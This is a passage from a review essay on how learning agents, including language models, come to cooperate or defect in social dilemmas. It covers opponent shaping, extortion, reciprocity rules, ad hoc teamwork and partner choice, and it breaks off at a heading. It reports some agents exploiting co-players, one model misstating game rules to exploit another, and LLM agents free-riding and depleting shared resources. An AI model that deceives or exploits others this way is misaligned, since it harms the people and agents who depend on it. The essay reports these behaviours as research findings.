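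When two agents extort each other, each has a reason to cooperate more. If Ann and Bob both play Press and Dyson's extortion strategy, neither gets more than the payoff for mutual defection. But Ann's strategy keeps her gain above that payoff at three times Bob's, so any change in his strategy that gives her 0.3 more also gives him 0.1 more, and he benefits from cooperating more. Ann benefits from cooperating more with Bob for the same reason. As both change, their strategies stop enforcing the unequal split.

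Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. In a mixed group, an agent that always defects can earn more by learning to extort the naive members, so universal defection is not an equilibrium. Without naive members, no agent sees its co-players learn in response to its behaviour, so none discovers that it could influence them.

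The same reasoning helps explain when LOLA agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many naive learning steps each LOLA agent assumed its co-player would take. With few steps, each agent's model stayed close to the real co-player, which was also trying to shape the other's learning, and the pair cooperated. With many steps, each agent modeled its co-player as a naive learner, and both then tried to extort each other and earned little.

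These methods divide agents into fast, naive learners, which update after each game or batch of games, and slow, learning-aware ones, which update only after a whole series. A designer has to decide in advance which agents belong to which group. Outside a laboratory, every agent may be learning at its own pace, and none may accept the naive role.

### Learning within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, do without this division. Their agents are sequence models, networks that process the whole history of a game and can therefore adapt during it through in-context learning. Training also changes their parameters slowly over many games, so the same agent can be both a fast and a slow learner.

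The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent, and the other half are against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy specifies the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of co-player it faces, so it must infer this from the moves.

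The agents probably do not learn to cooperate by copying these fixed partners. The game is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so a partner that reacts only to the agent's last move rewards steady cooperation only if its probability of cooperating is more than one half higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. That holds for one in eight random strategies of this kind. The partners in the experiment also react to their own last move, so this is only a rough guide, but defection probably gives the higher payoff against most of them.

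Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One was a standard form of actor-critic learning, in which each agent simply maximised its own reward. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, uses one network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent imagines how the next 15 rounds might go after each possible move, averages the rewards, and adjusts its predicted behaviour accordingly:

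π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(β × Q(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, a is a possible move, and p(a | h) is the network's predicted probability that the agent will make that move. Q(h, a) is the average reward in the imagined continuations, and π(a | h) is the improved probability. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β controls how strongly expected reward changes the agent's behaviour.

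For example, suppose the network gives each move a probability of 0.5, and cooperating earns 10 points more in the imagined games. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.11, and the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. The agent plays 20,000 games with these improved probabilities. A fresh network then trains on all the games collected so far, and the cycle repeats 30 times. Small improvements can accumulate because each new network learns to predict the improved behaviour.

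Agents trained with either method ended up cooperating with each other, averaged over ten random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers).

### Testing the explanation

Weis and colleagues argue that varied partners make agents adapt, that adapting makes them open to extortion, and that mutual extortion turns into cooperation. They tested each step in a separate experiment.

They first trained an agent with Predictive Policy Improvement against only the random fixed strategies. When it later met specific strategies such as tit-for-tat, it moved towards the best response within a single game. Because no single strategy would have suited all the partners it met in training, the agent had learned a general ability to work out what a co-player was doing.

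Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to use this to extort it. The new agent averaged about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the reward for mutual cooperation. In the actor-critic version, the new agent averaged about 1.25. Its play was more irregular, which suggests that it had found a specialised way to exploit its opponent in addition to ordinary extortion.

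In the third experiment, two of the extortioners trained against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other's in-context learning towards cooperation. Training then made this more cooperative behaviour part of their parameters, and they went on to cooperate. The result was weaker in the actor-critic version, which used five seeds. Those pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

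Two further tests removed parts of the original set-up. In one, the agents trained only against other learning agents, with no random fixed strategies, and ended in mutual defection. Without varied partners, they had no need to adapt during a game, so a co-player had no adaptation to shape. For the agents trained with Predictive Policy Improvement, this test also replaced the fixed strategies in the network's initial training games with random moves. The actor-critic agents had no such initial training and also defected, so for them, removing the varied partners was enough to cause defection.

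In the other test, the fixed partners remained, but each agent received at the start of the game either the probabilities of its co-player's fixed strategy or a marker that its co-player was a learner. These agents also ended up defecting. An agent that already knows what it faces has no reason to study its co-player's moves, so those moves cannot shape its behavior.

Together, these experiments are good evidence for the explanation in this one game. The ablations show that uncertainty about varied partners matters, and the staged experiments show how it could lead to cooperation. Early in mixed training, agents also tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it, as the explanation predicts. The actor-critic failures suggest that the last step is the least reliable.

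### Shaping between language models

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could reach cooperation in a similar way, because they already learn in context and have trained on varied behaviour. However, ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play does not lead language models to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families this way in three two-player dilemmas. The models often started out fairly cooperative, but they all learned to be greedy.

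Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turns out than the agent expected. For a move at time t, the method replaces Ann's advantage A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k), summed over all earlier times k]

where A₂(t) is Bob's advantage from the same move, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If things have gone well for Ann recently, the sum is positive, and she learns to favour moves that help Bob. If they have gone badly, she learns to favour moves that hurt him.

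Suppose βγ is 0.5 and Ann makes a move that leaves her 1 worse off and Bob 3 better off. After a good period, when the sum is 1, the move scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so she becomes more likely to repeat it. After a bad period, when the sum is −1, it scores −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so she becomes less likely to repeat it. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although the formula has no terms for cooperation or defection.

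After training with Advantage Alignment, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters cooperated with copies of itself in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and defected against an opponent that always defected. Piche and colleagues also devised a game called Trust-and-Split. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand that determines whether coins are worth 10 or 1 to that player. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. They do best over time by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which would earn each player about 50 a round. Greedy pairs averaged 27.5, while pairs trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6.

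Piche and colleagues also froze one of the trained agents and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it. The new model learned to cooperate. When they repeated this training against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which.

The method was not fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and Olmo, a model from another family, began producing malformed text in all three attempts. Training also requires each agent to know the other's advantages, although the trained agents can play without this information.

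*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS and its successors to a language model with two billion parameters. One copy, the shaper, updated its parameters after five games, while its co-player updated after each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its co-player 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners had earned 1 each. The shaper at first cooperated just often enough to keep its co-player cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating.

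Garcia Segura and colleagues also obtained mutual cooperation, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they had to change the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, which meant it no longer faced a dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already best for both players, so no change was necessary. Ordinary learners settled on the worse outcome in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper consistently reached the better one. The ability to shape a co-player therefore helps an agent reach the outcome its payoffs favor, but does not by itself make the agent cooperative. For a lone shaper facing a naive learner, the favored outcome is one where the shaper gets the larger share.

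Neither study tested Weis and colleagues' method of ordinary training against a wide range of unlabelled partners. Piche and colleagues came closest when they removed the shaping term but let each model play against its own earlier versions as well as the current one. All of those runs ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to each other to have the effect that random strategies had in Weis and colleagues' experiment.

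### Other games and larger groups

Weis and colleagues studied a single game with two players, small networks and fixed partners that remembered one round. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, which they regard as a good approximation to an endless game for networks this small. A more capable agent could count the rounds and learn to defect near the end.

Meulemans and colleagues tested a related method for training learning-aware agents in a simplified version of Clean Up. In this game, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, and each player would rather leave the cleaning to the other. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the work more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods.

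Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, compared several shaping methods in five games. Their own method, DUOS, trains a network to produce the agent's learning rule, which then uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience. Over 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner came to cooperate in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from how DUOS's strategy changed over time, not from the final strategy alone.

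Two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds, even when trained in separate runs. However, during self-play training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each agent with the average of the two agents' payoffs. This removes much of the conflict between them, so the result is weaker evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate by themselves than the result from Weis and colleagues.

Agents that use different shaping methods can also clash. When DUOS played Chicken against M-FOS and another shaper, neither side gave way and they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the other two had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and did not appear to shape its co-players.

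Opponent shaping is also harder in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to any number of agents by adding up the advantages of all the others. But the sum over Ann's past advantages is the same for every co-player, so if Bob has cheated her and Carol has not, the shaping term favours moves that hurt Carol as much as moves that hurt Bob. Ann's strategy could still treat them differently if she can observe who did what, but the term does not reward her for punishing Bob rather than Carol. Each agent's influence on the others' learning is also likely to shrink as the group grows, much as it does in Geng and colleagues' public goods games.

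### Whether cooperation under pressure is chosen

These agents cooperate because each has put pressure on the other, so a critic could say that they have given in rather than chosen to cooperate. In their introduction, Foerster and colleagues describe reciprocity as a robust feature of human life and note that it has appeared even between enemies at war, where neither side had much goodwill. A possible reply to the critic, then, is that an incentive does not rule out choice if people can choose to cooperate because it is in their interest.

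Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate because of their incentives, but they still decide to cooperate, just as a shopkeeper decides to give honest weight because her customers would otherwise leave. They can also choose to defect. The same agent that cooperates with another learner defects against many fixed strategies, although no one tells it which kind of opponent it faces. This is a form of executive autonomy, since the agent works out for itself how to pursue its reward.

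But the reply does not show that the agents have everything that makes the shopkeeper's honesty a choice. She can ask whether she would want to be honest even if nobody checked, and she may come to value honesty for its own sake. Like Q-learners, the agents have only their reward and cannot ask that question.

The pressure also differs from case to case. When two extortioners train each other into cooperation, both do better than they would by defecting, and neither accepts a smaller share. The naive learner that faces M-FOS, however, earns less than it could guarantee itself by always defecting, and it keeps cooperating only because its learning steps are too small to catch up with its co-player. The critic has a much stronger case here, because cooperating does not serve the goal the learner was pursuing.

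## Whether cooperation survives exploiters, new partners and change

Agents that learn to cooperate in the laboratory mostly do so with copies of themselves or with partners from the same training run. Outside it, they must also avoid exploitation, work with partners they have never met, and recover when their environment changes. An agent can do one of these and fail at another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects cannot be exploited but never cooperates, while one that always cooperates works well with every cooperative stranger but is exploited by every defector.

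### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

Tit-for-tat resists exploitation by copying the co-player's last move, but games like the Coin Game have no single move that counts as defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games. They first trained two policies through self-play. Agents that received only their own reward learned to defect, and agents that each received the sum of both rewards learned to cooperate. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps the defecting one in reserve.

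The agent decides when to switch by estimating how much its co-player gains by departing from the cooperative policy. It simulates how the game would continue after the co-player's actual move and after the move the cooperative policy would have made, assuming in both cases that the two players cooperate from then on. The difference in the co-player's reward is a debit, which the agent adds to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the co-player by defecting for long enough that the co-player loses more than a chosen multiple of the debit. It then returns to cooperation. For example, if the debit is 3, the multiple is 2 and each turn of punishment lowers the co-player's reward by half a point, the punishment must last more than 12 turns.

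The table gives results from the Coin Game.

| Strategy | Payoff with a copy of itself | Loss against a defector, compared with defecting | Co-player's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| **Always defect** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Learned tit-for-tat** | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| **Learned grim trigger** | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Learned tit-for-tat is the only one of the four that makes cooperation the better choice for the co-player. It still loses something to a defector because it tries cooperating again after every punishment. Grim trigger does badly even with a copy of itself. It defects forever once the co-player makes a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made, so even a harmless difference in how the co-player walks to a coin can trigger permanent defection. Learned tit-for-tat ignores such differences because the co-player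 gains nothing from them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new, selfish agents against fixed partners. The new agents learned to grab every coin when their partner always cooperated or always defected, but they learned to cooperate when their partner used learned tit-for-tat, and both players then earned more. However, the method requires the agent to know its co-player's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the debits.

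### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar switch, but the agent learns from its own rewards alone. It uses a model of how the co-player responds in place of the co-player's rewards. One neural network condenses the history of play into a few numbers that represent the co-player's current behaviour. Another uses those numbers and the present situation to predict how the co-player would reply to a move the agent might make.

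The agent then calculates two values for each of its moves:

cooperative value = Q(s, a, b) + w × Q(s, b̂, a)

defecting value = Q(s, a, b) − w × Q(s, b̂, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's move, b is the co-player's move, and b̂ is the reply the model predicts. The first term is the agent's ordinary Q-value. The second term stands in for the co-player's payoff. It swaps the two players' places to estimate what the agent would earn if it made the co-player's predicted move and the co-player made the agent's. The weight w determines how much the second term counts, and the two formulas can use different weights.

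In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Morri and colleagues use, a lone defector earns 4 instead of the usual 5. The table applies the formulas to a single round with w = 1, assuming the prediction is correct.

| Predicted reply | Agent's move | Own payoff | Payoff with places swapped | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
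| **Defect** | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| **Defect** | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative value favours cooperating even when the agent expects the co-player to defect, so an agent using only this value would be easy to exploit. When Morri and colleagues paired such an agent with one trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 a round and the PPO agent 3.7.

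The full method therefore trains a policy on each value and switches between them. A running statistic G tracks how far the co-player falls short of what the agent would have done in its place:

new G = max(0, old G + δ)

where δ is the value the agent would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value given the co-player's actual move. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets G to zero and goes back to cooperating.

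Suppose the agent's cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time, and consider only the current round's payoffs. When the agent cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0, so G rises by 2.7. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 3, so G falls by 0.3. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger punishment, while nine cooperative moves cancel the effect of a single defection.

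Morri and colleagues tested the method in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, the Traveler's Dilemma and CleanUp-Lite, a small version of Clean Up. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. The pair does best when both name 10, but each player gains by going slightly lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

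Pairs that used only the cooperative value reached the best possible total in the first three games, even when the two players had different payoffs. QMIX, an established method that trains agents on their combined reward, did not reach it. The harder test paired a switching agent with a PPO agent that was still learning. In one version, the switching agent acted as a teacher, with its policies frozen after earlier self-play. In the other, it learned both policies during the game. The table gives the pair's average total per round.

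| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO agents | Frozen teacher and PPO | Learning switcher and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

These are strong results for an agent that never sees its co-player's rewards. However, one training step averages over the co-player's policy, so the agent must be given that policy or estimate it.

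Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14, a PPO agent with a switching partner earned 16, and a PPO agent with an unconditionally cooperative partner earned 18. These are averages over five runs that varied a lot, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent punished mainly by zapping its co-player, which puts the co-player out of action for five rounds. A zapped agent cannot clean the river, so the punisher also gets fewer apples, which may explain why switching earned less than unconditional cooperation.

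The method works only for two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. Morri and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. Swapping places also requires both players to have the same moves and the same kind of game. A buyer could not estimate a seller's payoff this way if the two never face the same choices.

### Choosing among ready-made strategies

An agent can also resist exploitation by choosing among strategies that someone else designed. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-player games in which each player has two moves. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the other games, and they did worst in long games because they did not adapt to their partners. Only one algorithm, S++, ranked near the top on all six measures of success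 and at every game length.

S++ starts by computing a set of "experts" from the description of the game. Most are fixed strategies, such as one that insists on a fair split or one that bullies the co-player, but the set also includes a simple learning algorithm. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. It considers only experts that could earn at least that much, follows one of them for several rounds, and then moves its aspiration towards what it earned:

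new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff

where m is the number of rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the aspiration changes.

Suppose S++ begins a Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration of 4 and λᵐ is 0.9. Only an expert that exploits the co-player could earn that much. If the co-player resists and both earn 1 each period, the aspiration falls to 3.7, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. Mutual cooperation earns 3, so after four periods S++ can choose a cooperative expert. Crandall and colleagues observed this kind of progression in Chicken, where two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other and then turned to fair strategies. S++ kept bullying weaker learners, and it learned to give in to an algorithm that always bullied. S++ is therefore robust for its owner but does not always leave its partners a fair share.

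S++ did not reliably cooperate with people. In an early study, a person and S++ both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people did little better. Crandall and colleagues then developed S#, which can also send messages from a fixed list. Before each round, S# can propose a plan, threaten its partner, or comment on what happened. It also favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

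Pairs of S# agents cooperated much more than pairs of people. Many people abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable number broke their promises. S# usually did neither. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if people had maintained cooperation and kept their promises as often as S# did.

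S# depends heavily on its messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that without them, it often fails to cooperate with people. However, agents may not need to be perfectly honest to win cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language models that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents won as much cooperation as people give each other, even though they sometimes broke promises, as people do.

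S# has more executive autonomy than a tit-for-tat program, because its own payoffs determine which strategy it follows and when it abandons one. But its designers decided which kinds of expert to include and how to choose between them. If none of the experts suits a new partner, S# can only pick the best of them.

### Why copies make poor practice for strangers

Even agents with no conflict of interest can fail to work together. Two robots meeting in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Robots trained with copies of themselves settle on one convention and never need to learn the other. They pass each other without trouble but collide with a robot from another laboratory that learned the opposite.

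*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) measures how a new partner affects a trained team in a game between teams of fighters, healers and other specialists. The researchers took the winning team, whose agents had trained only with copies of themselves, and replaced one member with an agent trained by another method. Of the 25 replacements tested, 24 made the team do worse, by between 0.8 and 7.2 points a game. With four of them, the team lost more games than it won. The farther a replacement stood from its teammates, the more points the team lost. The four original teammates hardly moved from their usual positions, so they did little to accommodate the replacement.

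Researchers call the problem of working with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists three assumptions that define it: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and they all share an objective, although some may have other goals that do not conflict with it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the idea to language models that have to work together through ordinary conversation, without shared training or an agreed protocol.

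A common approach is to give the agent a set of possible partner types and let it work out which one it has met. Suppose a robot thinks its partner is equally likely to be a left-keeper, which steps left 90% of the time, or a right-keeper, which steps left 20% of the time. Each step to the left multiplies the odds of a left-keeper by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After three left steps the odds are about 91 to 1, and the robot can safely keep left too. This works only if the partner resembles one of the types, so designers need to anticipate a wide enough range of partners or generate that range through training.

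An agent trained with varied partners that each follow a single convention learns to follow whatever convention it meets. *ConventionPlay* (2026) points out that if the partner can adapt too, both may settle for a poor convention when a better one was available. Its agents train with some partners that know one convention and others that can switch between several. To do well, an agent has to test what its partner can do and steer it towards the best convention they can both follow. *ConventionPlay* reports that this beats earlier methods when partners can follow more than one convention.

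In a social dilemma, the agent also cannot assume that its partner shares its objective. An unexpected move may be an attempt to exploit it or just an unfamiliar way of cooperating. The learned grim trigger in the Coin Game treated every unexpected move as an attack. Learned tit-for-tat avoided this by measuring what the co-player gained, but Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work well together. Where this assumption fails, as in the corridor, the agent must also solve a coordination problem. A partner can also do serious damage without exploiting anyone, as Qwen did in the collective-risk game when it skipped the last payment and left its group just short.

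### Dilemmas with hidden rules

An agent in a new environment may need to learn the rules and the other agents' behaviour at the same time. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in two such games. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if agents keep a shared river clean. Agents make cleaning tools by picking up two parts, and they have to discover which orders work. There are nearly 58 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Hidden rules determine how many points an apple is worth and how quickly it regrows, depending on its colour and ripeness.

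Each set of rules stays in place for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents cannot talk, and each sees only its surroundings, but they keep notes between trials. Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies, using three sets of rules per game. Almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first because its agents spent less time testing tools, but for several models the improvement did not last.

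To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. It is 5 when all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 when one does 60% of the cleaning and the others do 10% each. The effective number fell over the trials for nearly every model.

A team can divide its work sensibly between cleaners and pickers, so a falling number does not always mean cooperation is failing. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their total cleaning and their rewards high, which fits a division of labour. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and also earned less. Their notes help explain why. After a good trial, one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Several agents reached the same conclusion at once, so too few cleaned.

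In OpenHarvest, every team eventually ate its last apple, after which nothing could regrow. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards alive the longest and averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the others. Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 52% for Sol, although it knew no more about the rules than Sol did. But even Claude's orchards died sooner after the second trial, when they had lasted longest. From the third trial on, nearly all of Claude's agents concluded that it was pointless to save apples that the others would eat.

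Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped harvesting with restraint, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the weaker models.

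Claude's cleaning may have been in its own interest, so it was not necessarily generous. Guo and colleagues measured the incentives with teams of GPT-6 Luna agents, some instructed to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector in a team of defectors, because hardly any apples grew without a cooperator. In OpenHarvest, defecting always earned an agent more than cooperating. Claude's behaviour among less cooperative models therefore roughly matched its own incentives in both games.

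The rules never change within an episode, so these experiments test how agents cope with an unfamiliar environment more than how they recover when a familiar one changes. The other agents' behaviour did change during an episode, and the models adapted by cooperating less.

### A few persistent defectors

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how a group reacts to a few agents that never cooperate. They placed 104 language-model agents in a network, where each agent played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its neighbours (six on average). In one condition, five agents were prompted to exploit trust and never forgive. With these defectors present, overall cooperation fell from 0.954 to 0.830 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 for GLM-4.7.

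These rates include the defectors' own moves, which explains part of the drop. If the other 99 GPT-5.5 agents had kept cooperating at their original rate, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.91. It fell to 0.830, so they must have cooperated in only about 87% of their moves.

Retaliation against the defectors also explains some of this drop, but only about one in twenty of the ordinary agents' games was against a defector (assuming that defectors had an average number of neighbours). Even if ordinary agents never cooperated in those games, they cooperated in at most about 92% of their moves with each other, down from 95%. The defectors therefore seem to have slightly reduced cooperation among the ordinary agents.

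The agents' memory may have contributed to this. Each agent saw its co-player's identity and their last three rounds together, so it could retaliate against one neighbour and trust the rest. But after every round it rewrote a note of at most two sentences about all its games, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. A single betrayal could therefore make an agent more cautious with everyone. The defectors stayed for all five rounds, so the experiment did not test whether cooperation would recover after they left.

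### How quickly to forgive

One ordinary agent in this study tried to restore cooperation with a neighbour that defected in every round. The agent cooperated in round 1, defected in round 2 after the neighbour's defection, cooperated in rounds 3 and 4 in the hope that the neighbour would respond, then gave up and defected in round 5. It earned 2 points and the neighbour earned 17. Tit-for-tat would have earned 4 points and limited the neighbour to 9.

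The attempt may have been reasonable, because the agent could not be sure whom it faced. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection, and one considers cooperating once to see whether the other will follow. With the usual payoffs, that player immediately loses 1 point but earns 3 points instead of 1 in each later round if the other reciprocates. With n rounds left after the attempt, it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is greater than 1/(2n). That chance must exceed 1% when 50 rounds remain and 25% when two remain. Long relationships therefore justify much more patience than a five-round game.

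This calculation takes the co-player's behaviour as given. If the agent forgives predictably, a co-player that looks for a best response will exploit it, which is why generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive only one defection in three. Agents that wait for evidence before punishing have the same problem. In the example with a threshold of 5, a co-player could defect once every ten rounds without triggering a punishment. The PPO agents that Morri and colleagues trained do not seem to have learned to do this. A lone defection reduces the pair's total from 6 to 4, so their average of 5.99 means that lone defections occurred in at most about 0.5% of rounds.

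Lowering the threshold would close the loophole but cause more false alarms. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this trade-off for both settings of their method, the threshold and the length of punishment. A higher threshold tolerates more errors in the agent's estimates but lets the co-player gain more before the agent punishes it. A longer punishment makes defection less attractive but harms both players more when the punishment is a mistake.

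They also suggest making each punishment harsher than the one before. Suppose an agent faces a constant defector for 10,000 rounds and tries cooperating for one round after each punishment. If every punishment lasts 10 rounds, the defector can exploit the agent about 900 times. If the punishments start at 10 rounds and double each time, it can do so only 10 times. But a well-meaning partner that sets off repeated false alarms will also face longer and longer punishments, until the agent is hardly more forgiving than grim trigger.

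All these rules depend on an agent being able to punish the defector without hurting anyone else. An agent can do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each game involves only one co-player. In OpenHarvest, an agent that stops saving apples punishes the whole group, including anyone who was still saving them. Agents there can also zap a particular rival, and one Claude agent tried this on the model that was stripping the most trees. The agent later noted that zapping the rival once or twice had not stopped the stripping.

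## How partner choice, contracts and learned rules hold cooperation in place

The agents in OpenHarvest could not leave a greedy team for a more careful one, charge a rival for the trees it stripped, or stop it from picking the last apple. Designers can add any of these options. Doing so changes the setting rather than the agents, so it can help even when nobody knows how the agents work or controls how they learn.

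### Choosing whom to play with

Q-learners that would otherwise defect can learn to cooperate if they choose their own partners, as Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). In each round, every agent sees the last move each of the others made, whoever it was against, and then picks one of them as a partner. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of the usual 5. Agents get no reward for the choice of partner itself.

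Agents that others pick more often play more games. A defector that nobody picks plays one game a round and earns at most 4, while a cooperator that two others pick plays three games and earns 9 if all its partners cooperate.

With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also defected at first, because they could not yet tell good partners from bad ones. Next they learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. But cooperators got to play more often as a result, so cooperating became more rewarding, and agents began to defect against partners that had just defected. After about 15,000 training episodes, most agents followed a rule like tit-for-tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

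The agents learned this rule themselves; the designers supplied only a record of past moves and a choice of partners. The agents enforced it by retaliating and by picking someone else. But the rule responds to a partner's last move, no matter whom it was against, so an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector in the next round, and others avoid it. Unconditional cooperators benefit from the punishment without being avoided, and for part of the training they earned the most. If they spread too far, defectors could return, as in other tit-for-tat populations.

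The agents also need a public record of everyone's last move, which many real settings lack. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, removed this record, so that each agent remembered only what others had last done to it. Mutual cooperation then stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when agents also used the matches in which others had picked them to learn whom to choose.

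Adding a single witness made a much bigger difference. When one randomly chosen agent watched each game and remembered both moves, a population of 30 reached mutual cooperation in more than 90% of games. With 50 agents the rate fell to about 85%, but a second witness brought it back above 90%. Agents with witnesses picked 4.3 different partners per episode on average, compared with 1.5 for agents that relied on their own experience. Leung and colleagues suggest that agents with little information keep returning to partners they know, which leaves them exposed when one of those partners changes its strategy.

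More information can also reduce cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents choose partners and varied what the agents knew when deciding how to play. When agents saw only a partner's last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% if they were also told who the partner was. Knowing identities let defectors single out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. When agents saw five or ten past moves, knowing the partner's identity made no significant difference.

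### Why the agents have to differ

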